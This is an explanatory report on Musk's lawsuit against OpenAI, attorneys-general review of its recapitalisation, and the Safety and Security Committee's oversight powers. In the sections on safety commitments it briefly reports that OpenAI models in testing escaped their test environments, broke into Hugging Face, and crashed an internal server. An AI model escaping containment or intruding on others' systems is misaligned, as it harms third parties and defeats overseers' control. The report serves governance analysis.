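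But in private notes from that November, Brockman wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B Corp is a for-profit company with a social mission. He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

The notes mattered most to Musk's fraud claim. In California, a promise is fraudulent if the person making it does not intend to keep it. A laboratory could therefore be liable for fraud if it promised a donor independent safety testing while planning to skip it, even if the gift created no trust. It would not be liable for fraud if it meant the promise and later changed its mind.

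OpenAI replied, correctly, that most of Musk's money had arrived before these assurances. But he paid just under $10 million towards its office rent after he left the board in February 2018. Gonzalez Rogers said the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, describing what a jury might conclude rather than making a finding herself.

She also let Musk pursue a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties. In a 2018 email, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that its founders could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge held that this email and other documents could show that Microsoft knew of the alleged breach. She dismissed two other claims against the company.

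### The trial

By the time the case reached a jury, no fraud claims remained. Musk was suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft for aiding the breach. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness should be returned.

These are mostly equitable claims, which judges traditionally decide without a jury. Gonzalez Rogers proposed an advisory jury, whose verdict a judge may accept or reject, and a separate phase in which she alone would decide remedies. Both sides and Microsoft accepted the proposal on 16 April 2026, as Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*.

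The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, summed up the case as "You can't steal a charity". He compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and sued only after founding a competitor, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

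AI safety was largely outside the dispute. Musk called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about advanced AI, as a witness. When Molo asked what Russell could discuss, Gonzalez Rogers said that existential risk, the possibility of AI destroying humanity or permanently ruining its future, was beyond the scope of the trial.

### What Musk asked for

Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure and order a payment of up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). He had changed his request in April so that any money would go to the nonprofit instead of to him.

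The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) gives the sum as up to $134 billion. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times the $38 million he gave. The calculation treats his money more like a founding investment than a gift for rent and salaries, and no judge has decided whether that is a sound way to measure a charity's loss.

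If a donor proves a breach in a charitable trust case, the judge can remove the people in charge, reverse transactions and return property to its charitable purpose. However, none of the remedies Musk requested would have set a standard for releasing AI models. Even if the court had removed Altman, the new chief executive could have been more or less cautious than he was.

### The verdict

The nine jurors began deliberating on Monday 18 May and took less than two hours. Gonzalez Rogers had started the remedies phase the same morning, and Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk announced that there was a verdict. The jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide any other questions.

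Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims from the bench. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

Some coverage made the result sound broader than it was. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI and its executives of breaching the charitable trust, but the jury never considered whether they had breached it.

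William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one". He was partly right, because the jurors had to weigh evidence about what Musk knew and when. But Savitt also said they had found that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization", which they did not decide. Molo more accurately said there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust".

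### Why the claims were too late

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. In California, the period for these claims starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has enough information that he should have discovered it. The American Bazaar listed a separate cut-off date for each claim.

| Claim | Time limit | Too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
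| Unjust enrichment | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

The first two dates run back from the day Musk filed the federal lawsuit. The third runs back from the day he added Microsoft.

OpenAI had plenty of evidence that Musk knew enough before those dates:

- Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that OpenAI's leaders were swindling him, and he stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million.
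- In August 2018, Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary. He did not reply.
- In March 2019, Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement. Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.
- In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

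The 2020 remark is especially damaging. Musk also wrote at the time that the licence seemed like "the opposite of open", which is very close to what he later accused OpenAI of in court.

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden the extent of the change. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had given him the details of the profit cap or told him that substantially all of the nonprofit's assets had moved to the new company. Musk argued that he learned the truth only when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in January 2023, though an account republished by traeai gives the date he claimed as 2022.

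He also argued that the breach was not complete until the 2023 investment, which he said removed the limits on profit. That overstates the change, because the deal still capped Microsoft's profits, though the cap was high and rising.

In January, Gonzalez Rogers had thought both accounts plausible enough to need a trial. The jurors had to decide only whether the time limit for suing had started to run before the cut-off dates, not which event started it.

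### The problem with gradual change

The three-year limit makes a charity's mission harder to enforce, because charities often drift from their missions in small steps. Someone who sues at the first sign of trouble may have too little evidence of a breach, but if they wait for more, they may find that the three years began at that first sign.

Suppose a donor gives an AI institute $5 million on the written condition that outside experts test every model before release. In 2027 the institute lets its own staff run some of the tests, and in 2029 it ends outside testing. If the donor sues in 2031, the institute will argue that the suit is too late because the breach began in 2027 and the donor knew about it. The donor's best reply is that each untested release broke the condition again and started a new three-year period for suing. California courts accept that reasoning for some recurring obligations,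 but it would still be too late to sue over the earliest releases.

OpenAI announced its 2019 restructuring publicly, so it may be too late for anyone else to challenge it. The October 2025 recapitalisation is a separate event, and a director or donor with standing who thought it was a breach of trust would probably have until October 2028 to sue under a three-year limit. The verdict would not bind that person, because it concerned only what Musk knew.

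### What remains undecided

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust. The trial produced no finding on whether Musk's gifts created one, whether he attached the two terms he described, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves at the charity's expense. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by commentators at the University of Western Australia, notes that the jury did not consider whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission.

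The January order is the ruling most useful to future plaintiffs. It holds that a donor can sue an AI charity in California, even after giving through an intermediary, and that a gift can create a trust when its purpose matches the charity's existing mission. Other judges may follow the order but are not required to. Because Musk lost for suing too late, OpenAI has not needed to appeal it.

The case also did not test a promise of safe deployment. If Musk had won on every claim, the judgment would have established that OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit and share its technology. A later plaintiff could have cited it to show that founding promises bind an AI charity, but would still have had to prove that safety was one of those promises.

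### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk announced the day after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. By 26 May his lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase on the antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).

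The second phase could delay the appeal, because a losing party normally has to wait to appeal until the trial court has resolved every claim. But the judge can enter a separate final judgment on the claims she has already tried, which would let the appeal go ahead sooner.

Because the jury was advisory, an appeals court would review the judge's own decision. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such a verdict helps make the outcome legitimate but technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, and the date by which Musk should have discovered the alleged breach is largely a question of fact. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers doubted an appeal on such a question would succeed.

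Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal mistake, for example in how the court defined the start of the limitation period. Even then, the Ninth Circuit would probably send the case back for another trial, because there are no findings on the alleged breach for it to review.

The claims still on hold are mainly about competition, and none concerns whether OpenAI adhered to its charitable purpose. Musk's side alleges violations of federal and California antitrust law, unfair competition and false advertising. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business.

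### The attorney general's longer deadline

The filing deadline that defeated Musk's claims does not apply to California's attorney general. Section 12596 of the state's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years after a claim arises to sue a charitable corporation, or its directors and officers, to enforce a charitable trust or recover charitable property.

If OpenAI breached a trust by moving its staff and technology into the for-profit company in 2019, the attorney general could in principle sue until 2029. The attorney general could sue over the recapitalisation until 2035. The attorney general also does not have to prove that a donor attached terms to a gift, because the claim can be based on the purposes in the charity's certificate of incorporation.

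## How attorneys general police a charity's move into business

An attorney general who hears about a restructuring before it closes doesn't need to worry about time limits. The office can ask questions, demand changes and, if the charity refuses, ask a court to stop the deal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both reviewed OpenAI's plans before it restructured, and neither had to sue.

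### What California's attorney general can do

The main California statute is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. It covers charities from other states that do business or hold property in California, so it applies to OpenAI. *Section 12598* of the California Government Code (2024) gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and making sure charities comply with their articles of incorporation.

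Supervision begins with registration. A charity must register within 30 days of first receiving charitable assets and renew its registration every year, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Laws*. The attorney general can suspend or revoke the registration if the charity breaks the Act.

The office can also investigate without first going to court. Section 12588, quoted in the *Petition for Attorney General Action*, lets it summon people to testify under oath and produce records to check whether a charity is carrying out its stated purposes. At an AI charity, those records could include the test results directors saw before approving a release. A private plaintiff usually has to sue to get such evidence.

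Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code also requires a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside its usual activities. The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* sets the threshold at 75 per cent of the assets, by either book value or market value, and treats related transactions as one. If a charitable laboratory with $100 million in assets moved $40 million of software to a company in March and another $40 million in a related transfer in April, it would have to give notice of an $80 million transfer. The notice must mention any opposition that the charity knows about or expects.

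A notice requirement gives the attorney general less power than a consent requirement, because after receiving notice the attorney general must still persuade a judge to block the transfer. California requires nonprofits that run hospitals to obtain the attorney general's written consent, under the Corporations Code's article on *Health Facilities*, but it has no equivalent rule for AI laboratories.

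OpenAI's 2019 transfer of staff and technology shows how the notice rule can fail. The petitioners said that OpenAI should have reported the transfer under section 5913. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in a letter that it had reported the new structure to the attorney general, and cited an annual renewal form dated 30 November 2020. That was too late to serve as a warning, since OpenAI had announced the new company more than a year and a half earlier. The lawyers could have argued that section 5913 binds only charities incorporated in California, but they did not raise this in the letter.

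A charity can also ask the attorney general in advance whether the office would oppose a change to its articles as a breach of charitable trust. A laboratory could ask this before removing a safety commitment from its purpose clause, though it does not have to.

If a case does go to court, the attorney general has several remedies.

| Remedy | What the attorney general must show |
|---|---|
| An order stopping or correcting the conduct, or damages | A breach of charitable trust |
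| Removal of directors, with a ban on re-election | Fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of a director's legal duties |
| A civil penalty of up to $10,000 | A violation of the Act with intent to deceive or defraud |
| Repayment of the state's legal and expert costs | A court order in an enforcement action |

The power to remove directors comes from section 5223 of the California Corporations Code, and the penalty from section 12591.1 of the California Government Code. A $10,000 penalty would be negligible for a large AI laboratory. Removal is a much more serious threat because it affects the directors personally and would change who supervises the company.

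California's attorney general has far more charities to oversee than the office can monitor. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), Chief Justice Guerrero noted that the state had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets, and that the attorney general had acknowledged being unable to "work alone".

### What Delaware's attorney general can do

Delaware has no general register of charities, and its attorney general relies mainly on the common law. The Delaware Department of Justice describes her as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She can sue in the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, and in an extreme case ask it to revoke a corporation's charter.

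These powers do not guarantee success. Delaware's attorney general, Oberly, was a party to *Oberly v. Kirby*, but the court left Fred Kirby in charge of the foundation. Mat Marshall, a spokesman for the current attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said that state intervention over a corporate charter "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

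### Why most reviews end in a negotiated agreement

Both sides usually have good reasons to settle. An attorney general who sues must commit staff for years and may lose, especially in Delaware, where judges give a charity's directors wide discretion. A settlement can also include terms a judge would be unlikely to order. For example, OpenAI promised California it would keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its mission and its directors' legal duties.

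A charity moving into business usually cannot risk a long delay. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the company's recent investments were conditional on "near-term structure changes". If a lawsuit had frozen the restructuring for two years, OpenAI could have lost that money even if it eventually won the case. An attorney general therefore has the most bargaining power before a deal closes and loses much of it afterwards, because undoing the deal would disrupt investors and employees.

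Settling is convenient but has drawbacks for the public. A settlement produces no ruling on what the law requires, so the next charity and the next attorney general have little guidance. Most of the evidence stays private. People who think the terms are too weak cannot appeal, and the attorney general who accepted them may have other priorities, such as jobs and tax revenue.

### Blue Cross of California

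The usual model for these negotiations comes from the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers across the country became for-profit companies. The largest early case was Blue Cross of California.

In 1993 Blue Cross moved most of its business into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public for roughly $500 million. The nonprofit kept the rest. Blue Cross argued that it had not converted to a for-profit, and so owed nothing to charity, because the nonprofit still existed and controlled the business.

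The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans at the time, had allowed Blue Cross to restructure. After consumer groups and legislators protested, the department demanded that Blue Cross dedicate the full value of its assets to charity. At one stage Blue Cross offered about $100 million. Under the final agreement, in 1996, two new foundations received more than $3 billion, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. The foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, both work to improve Californians' health.

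The foundations received about 30 times what Blue Cross had offered, which is why OpenAI's critics kept citing the case. The California Endowment, which came out of the Blue Cross conversion, signed the April 2025 petition, as did the California Wellness Foundation, which came out of the conversion of another health plan, Health Net. OpenAI had recruited Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, to the commission advising it on its charitable work.

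OpenAI's lawyers answered that the comparison "misses the mark" because OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting and because the earlier cases relied on statutes that do not apply to AI companies. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because Blue Cross had said much the same about its own nonprofit. The second is largely right. The law the lawyers cited, on transfers of health facilities, took effect only after the Blue Cross agreement, but regulators already had special powers over health plans, whereas Bonta had only general charity law.

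### What the health-insurer model leaves out

The Blue Cross agreement protected the value of the charity's assets but gave the new foundations no say in how the insurer treated its customers. The foundations sold their shares over the following years. In 2010 the business, by then called Anthem Blue Cross, announced premium increases of up to 39 per cent for some Californians who bought their own insurance. The foundations could pay for research into the effects but could not stop the increases.

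An AI laboratory that converted on the same terms would become a wealthy foundation and a company with no charitable duties. If the company then released a dangerous model, the foundation could spend money to limit the damage but could not have prevented the release.

Hospital reviews are a better precedent for controlling conduct. Because a hospital sale needs the attorney general's consent, the office can attach conditions about how the buyer runs the hospital. In 2015 Kamala Harris, then attorney general, allowed Prime Healthcare to buy the Daughters of Charity hospitals on conditions that included keeping several of them open for ten years. Prime withdrew from the deal. Such conditions can bind a business long after a sale, but they usually expire. They are also easier to write for hospitals than for AI, because an inspector can see whether an emergency room is open, while experts may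 disagree about whether a model is safe.

### The first inquiries and the December 2024 plan

Public Citizen, a consumer group, began writing to both attorneys general after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. It argued that OpenAI no longer operated as a nonprofit and that any company taking control should pay a separate charity for that control.

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after reports that OpenAI planned to restructure. On 6 December, Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI, asking it to provide details of the plan and the value of OpenAI's assets by 8 January. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that his investigation had lasted "a year and a half", which would mean it began in spring 2024, before the plan was public.

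Six days after Bonta's office sent its questions, Meta, one of OpenAI's largest competitors, asked him to stop the conversion. Meta argued that start-ups would otherwise use charitable status until they were ready to make money. The argument is reasonable even though Meta stood to benefit from stopping the conversion.

Under the plan OpenAI published on 27 December, a public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares and pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science. This closely resembled the health-insurer model, in which a well-funded charity is separate from the business.

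Three days later, Jennings disclosed her review in a brief to the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Musk welcomed the investigation but replied that Delaware had already "dropped the regulatory ball", in the words of Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). He had a point, since OpenAI had moved its staff and technology out of the nonprofit more than five years earlier, but Jennings could still influence the new transaction.

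### The coalition letters and the May 2025 reversal

The attorneys general received two major appeals in April 2025. In a petition to Bonta that largely followed the Blue Cross model, nonprofits asked for independent charities to receive the full value of OpenAI's charitable assets, including the value of control. *Not for Private Gain*, addressed to both attorneys general, instead asked them to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control.

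The second request is better suited to a promise of safety, because an independent charity without votes in the company could not delay a model's release. But the petitioners had a good reason to want independence, because control of the company achieves little if the charity's board does not use it.

That month, Bonta also refused to let Musk sue on the public's behalf as a relator, which left the negotiations to the two states.

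On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by attorneys general Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers also mentioned discussions with both offices and advice from civic leaders. The attorneys general clearly influenced the decision, but it is hard to say how much, because OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit and public criticism from former employees.

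Jennings then spent months examining the new plan. Owen Lefkon, the state's fraud and consumer protection director, led her team, which had help from the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis & Company. A state office that rarely handles such cases would have struggled to check the finances of one of the world's most valuable private companies without these advisers.

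### The September 2025 warning and the October decisions

The review had been mostly about control and money until several deaths led the attorneys general to consider the safety of OpenAI's existing products as well. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him on how to kill himself. On 5 September Bonta and Jennings wrote to the company that "the recent deaths are unacceptable", according to Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*.

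Bonta and Jennings wrote in their letter that ensuring AI's safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. A week earlier, 44 attorneys general had warned several technology companies, including Meta and Google, about chatbots and children. Bonta and Jennings could go further with OpenAI because it belonged to a charity.

No court has confirmed that the mission imposes such a duty, but the attorneys general could apply pressure without a ruling because OpenAI still wanted them not to oppose its restructuring. Later that month Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman and by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

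OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalisation on 10 and 13 October, a year after Delaware opened its review. By then most of the negotiations were over. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the next day. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions on nonprofit control, safety decisions and notice of future changes.

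California agreed only that it "shall not object" to OpenAI's recapitalisation, provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and it reserved all its rights. The agreement also states that it does not decide anyone's rights in other litigation. MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition* later described the two attorneys general as having "approved" the recapitalisation, which overstates their commitment. *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that both offices can still go to court if a dispute arises.

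### How much the nonprofit's share was worth

Investors had recently valued the whole company at about $500 billion, which made the Foundation's 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion. It is harder to judge whether that stake was a fair exchange for what the nonprofit gave up.

While OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, critics proposed two ways to price the nonprofit's interest. In October 2024 Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, estimated that control alone was worth at least $30 billion, or about 19 per cent of the $157 billion at which investors valued OpenAI that month. The petitioners set a minimum of $97.4 billion for all the charitable assets, which matched the offer from Musk's group. The Foundation's final stake was worth more than $97.4 billion. But Musk's offer was about 32 per cent of the $300 billion valuation reported when he made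 it, and the same share of $500 billion would have been about $162 billion.

OpenAI replied that Musk's bid was irrelevant because the nonprofit was not selling control. This answers Weissman's argument well, since a charity that keeps control does not need to be paid for it. But it does not settle the value of the nonprofit's other main asset, its right to all profits above the investors' caps.

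*Not for Private Gain* warned that removing the caps could move a huge amount of wealth from the public to shareholders. The amount would depend on OpenAI's success. In a hypothetical case where the caps gave investors the first $500 billion the company ever paid out and the nonprofit the rest, removing them would shift money to shareholders only if total payouts exceeded $500 billion.

| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | 26 per cent share |
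|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $4 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $1.04 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the charity if the total is below about $676 billion, and worse above that. The example leaves out the Foundation's warrant, any dilution from new shares, and the yearly rise in some of the real caps.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the old structure had driven investors away and that the new one would give the nonprofit quicker access to money. A claim on distant profits is worth little if the company cannot raise enough capital to earn them. The petitioners' own figures partly support this argument. They calculated that under the old structure the nonprofit would receive no profits for years, and then at most 2 per cent for the foreseeable future. But the nonprofit gave up its claim on the extraordinary profits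 that AGI might bring in exchange for a larger share of more ordinary ones.

Outsiders cannot check whether the price was right, because neither the Delaware announcement nor the California agreement includes a valuation. The California agreement relies on information from OpenAI that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Investment banks use similar wording when they advise that a price falls within an acceptable range. A price within that range could still be lower than the charity could have negotiated.

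Some critics also doubted that anyone had bargained hard enough for the charity. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, part of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, objected to the same people serving on both boards and said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Jennings's use of Moelis partly answers this concern, because the bank worked for the state, not OpenAI.

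The price of control could become an issue again. The California agreement lets the Foundation's board give up its Class N shares after giving the attorney general at least 21 days' notice. By OpenAI's reasoning, the Foundation would then have to be paid for control. At the proportion Weissman suggested, control of a $500 billion company would be worth about $95 billion.

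## The 2025 safety commitments to California and Delaware, and the record since

California and Delaware attached about 20 conditions to the recapitalisation. Several concern money or the location of OpenAI's offices. The safety conditions cover who can stop a model's release, what those people may consider and what OpenAI must tell the attorneys general.

The terms appear in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI and in Delaware's Statement of No Objection. The two documents largely match, though their numbering differs. Only California obtained a promise that both headquarters would stay in the state and a right to notice before either moves.

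California's document is a two-party agreement with a clause on disputes, so the state's attorney general can sue on it as a contract. Delaware's is a statement by Attorney General Jennings. The Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's commitments as a condition of issuing the statement, but in court Jennings would probably rely more on the legal duties of the Foundation's directors.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on each commitment. The campaign, which opposed the restructuring, used only public information, so a grade of "presumed compliant" means it had found no sign of a breach.

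| Commitment | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph | Not For Private Gain's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | 8 | 6 | Potentially noncompliant |
| SSC oversees safety and has an approval right | 9 | 7 | Presumed compliant |
| SSC chair sits only on the Foundation's board | 10 | 8 | Presumed compliant |
| SSC can halt releases | 11 | 9 | Compliant |
| OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | 12 | 10 | Partially compliant |
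| Company gives the Foundation staff and resources | 13 | 11 | Potentially noncompliant |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | 14 | 12 | To be determined |
| Company publishes a yearly report on its mission | 17 | 15 | To be determined |
| Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | 18 | 16 | Presumed compliant |
| Foundation gives 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 | Presumed compliant |

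### Safety decisions and the mission-only rule

Paragraph 8 of the California agreement exempts safety decisions from a public benefit corporation's usual balancing of interests. It requires OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation to make the directors consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers decisions by SSC members.

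According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI put the rule in Article III of the company's certificate. The company cannot amend that article without the Foundation's written approval.

Paragraph 8 forbids directors from putting shareholders' wealth ahead of the mission, but it leaves open whether they can treat revenue as a means of achieving the mission. Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help criminals break into hospital networks, and that fixing it would take three months and cost $3 billion in sales. The directors could not release the model unfixed to spare shareholders the loss. But they might argue that the $3 billion would pay for research that benefits humanity, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. OpenAI's lawyers made similar arguments in 2025 when they defended the company's commercial work.

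The Foundation's warrant pays out only if the share price rises steeply, and Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC towards speed. A committee member could not lawfully approve a release to enrich investors, but might approve one in the belief that a larger endowment would serve humanity.

Neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts professor who noticed that OpenAI's tax return no longer included the word "safely", therefore expects that "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it", Gioino reported. This is a serious problem when directors sincerely misjudge a risk, because paragraph 8 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. It matters less when the dispute is about their motive. If a board paper recommended a release because a delay would hurt the share price, a judge could find a breach without deciding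 how dangerous the model was.

The agreement does not closely define "safety and security issues." Paragraph 8 includes everything that SSC members do in that role, but the committee's job is to oversee safety and security, so the definition is partly circular. The phrase plainly covers releasing a model that can help design a pathogen, but it may not cover a decision to lobby against a safety law. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly extend to lobbying.

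The campaign's grade of "potentially noncompliant" relies on OpenAI's safety incidents, especially the July 2026 attack in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Those incidents are weak evidence of a breach of paragraph 8, which applies to directors. Employees seem to have made most of the decisions that Not For Private Gain criticised, such as resuming cyber tests three days after AI agents had crashed an internal server. Directors can also make a bad decision while considering only the mission, so proving a breach would require records of what they discussed.

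### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024 as an advisory committee to the full board, with Bret Taylor as chair and Altman among its first members (OpenAI, 2024). A written resolution of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024, gave the committee its present authority. At the time of the recapitalisation, its members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs it.

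Paragraphs 9 to 11 of the California agreement keep the SSC as a committee of the Foundation, not the company, and give it these powers:

- It oversees safety and security processes for "model development and deployment" throughout OpenAI.
- It has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group.
- It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems".
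- Its chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees.

The committee can halt a release even when it would be allowed under the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to decide when a model is safe enough to release. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework did not reflect this power. The committee still has the power under the agreement, but employees who follow the framework could overlook it.

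The exact scope of the approval right is not public. Paragraph 9 defines it as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and OpenAI has published neither the September 2024 resolution nor the contract. So outsiders cannot tell whether the company needs the committee's consent before each major release or may go ahead unless the committee objects. Under the agreement, California's attorney general should have copies of the contract and any material amendments.

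The committee's chair receives everything the company regularly shares with its own board, plus any other safety material it gives that board. If managers keep a failed test from the company's board, these provisions do not entitle the chair to hear about it. The committee could still ask under its general power to review safety processes, but it would need to know what to ask about.

The committee's power over OpenAI's unreleased models is also uncertain. Its oversight covers development, but the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release. The Hugging Face attack came from models in testing, and the committee could presumably have required stronger barriers around those tests. If the committee tried to stop a training run, OpenAI could argue that this goes further than halting a release. The committee could reply that pausing training is simply another measure to reduce risk.

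These powers are narrower than the nonprofit's old ones. In written testimony to the Senate in 2023, Altman said that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The 2025 agreement does not reserve them. OpenAI Group can now sell AGI as it would any other product, unless the SSC stops it on safety grounds.

### How the committee has used its powers

The best public evidence comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

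Kolter was under oath and in a position to know, so his testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives. But in the passages quoted, he did not name the models or give dates. The committee has existed since 2024, so one or both requests may have come before the October 2025 agreement. He also described only requests that the company agreed to, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if it refused one.

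OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up or postpone a release for safety reasons. However, CBS News attributed the decision to the company, so the report does not show that the SSC used its power.

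OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. It has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee that models had been escaping their test environments for weeks before the attack. If nobody did, the problem was how information reached the committee, and a stronger power to halt releases would not have helped.

### Staff and resources for the Foundation

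A committee of part-time directors cannot check a large laboratory's work without help. Under paragraph 13, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. These can include employees, unpublished research and access to models. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

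As written, this is one of the strongest terms in the agreement. If the SSC wanted ten engineers to repeat the company's tests on a new model, the Foundation's board could insist on getting them. But the board has to ask for them, and most of its members also govern the company that would bear the cost.

There is little sign that the board has asked for such help. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the recapitalisation. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still had no chief executive by September. Its announced hires were for grants and general operations, not for supervising the company. One of them, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, runs a grant programme on AI resilience.

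Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave OpenAI's view at the trial. Asked whether the nonprofit employed people for AI safety research, he said that the public benefit corporation does the research and "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". It makes sense to keep safety research in the company that builds the models, but Taylor's description leaves out the Foundation's job, under the agreement, of checking that company's safety decisions.

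*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published about a year after the agreement, goes further and states that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly. No paragraph contains that requirement. Paragraph 13 requires the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, so the company breaks it only by failing to provide something. If the Foundation's board never asked for help, an attorney general could argue that leaving the SSC without staff falls short of the directors' duty under paragraph 5 to act with care and in support of the mission.

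### Directors who serve only on the Foundation's board

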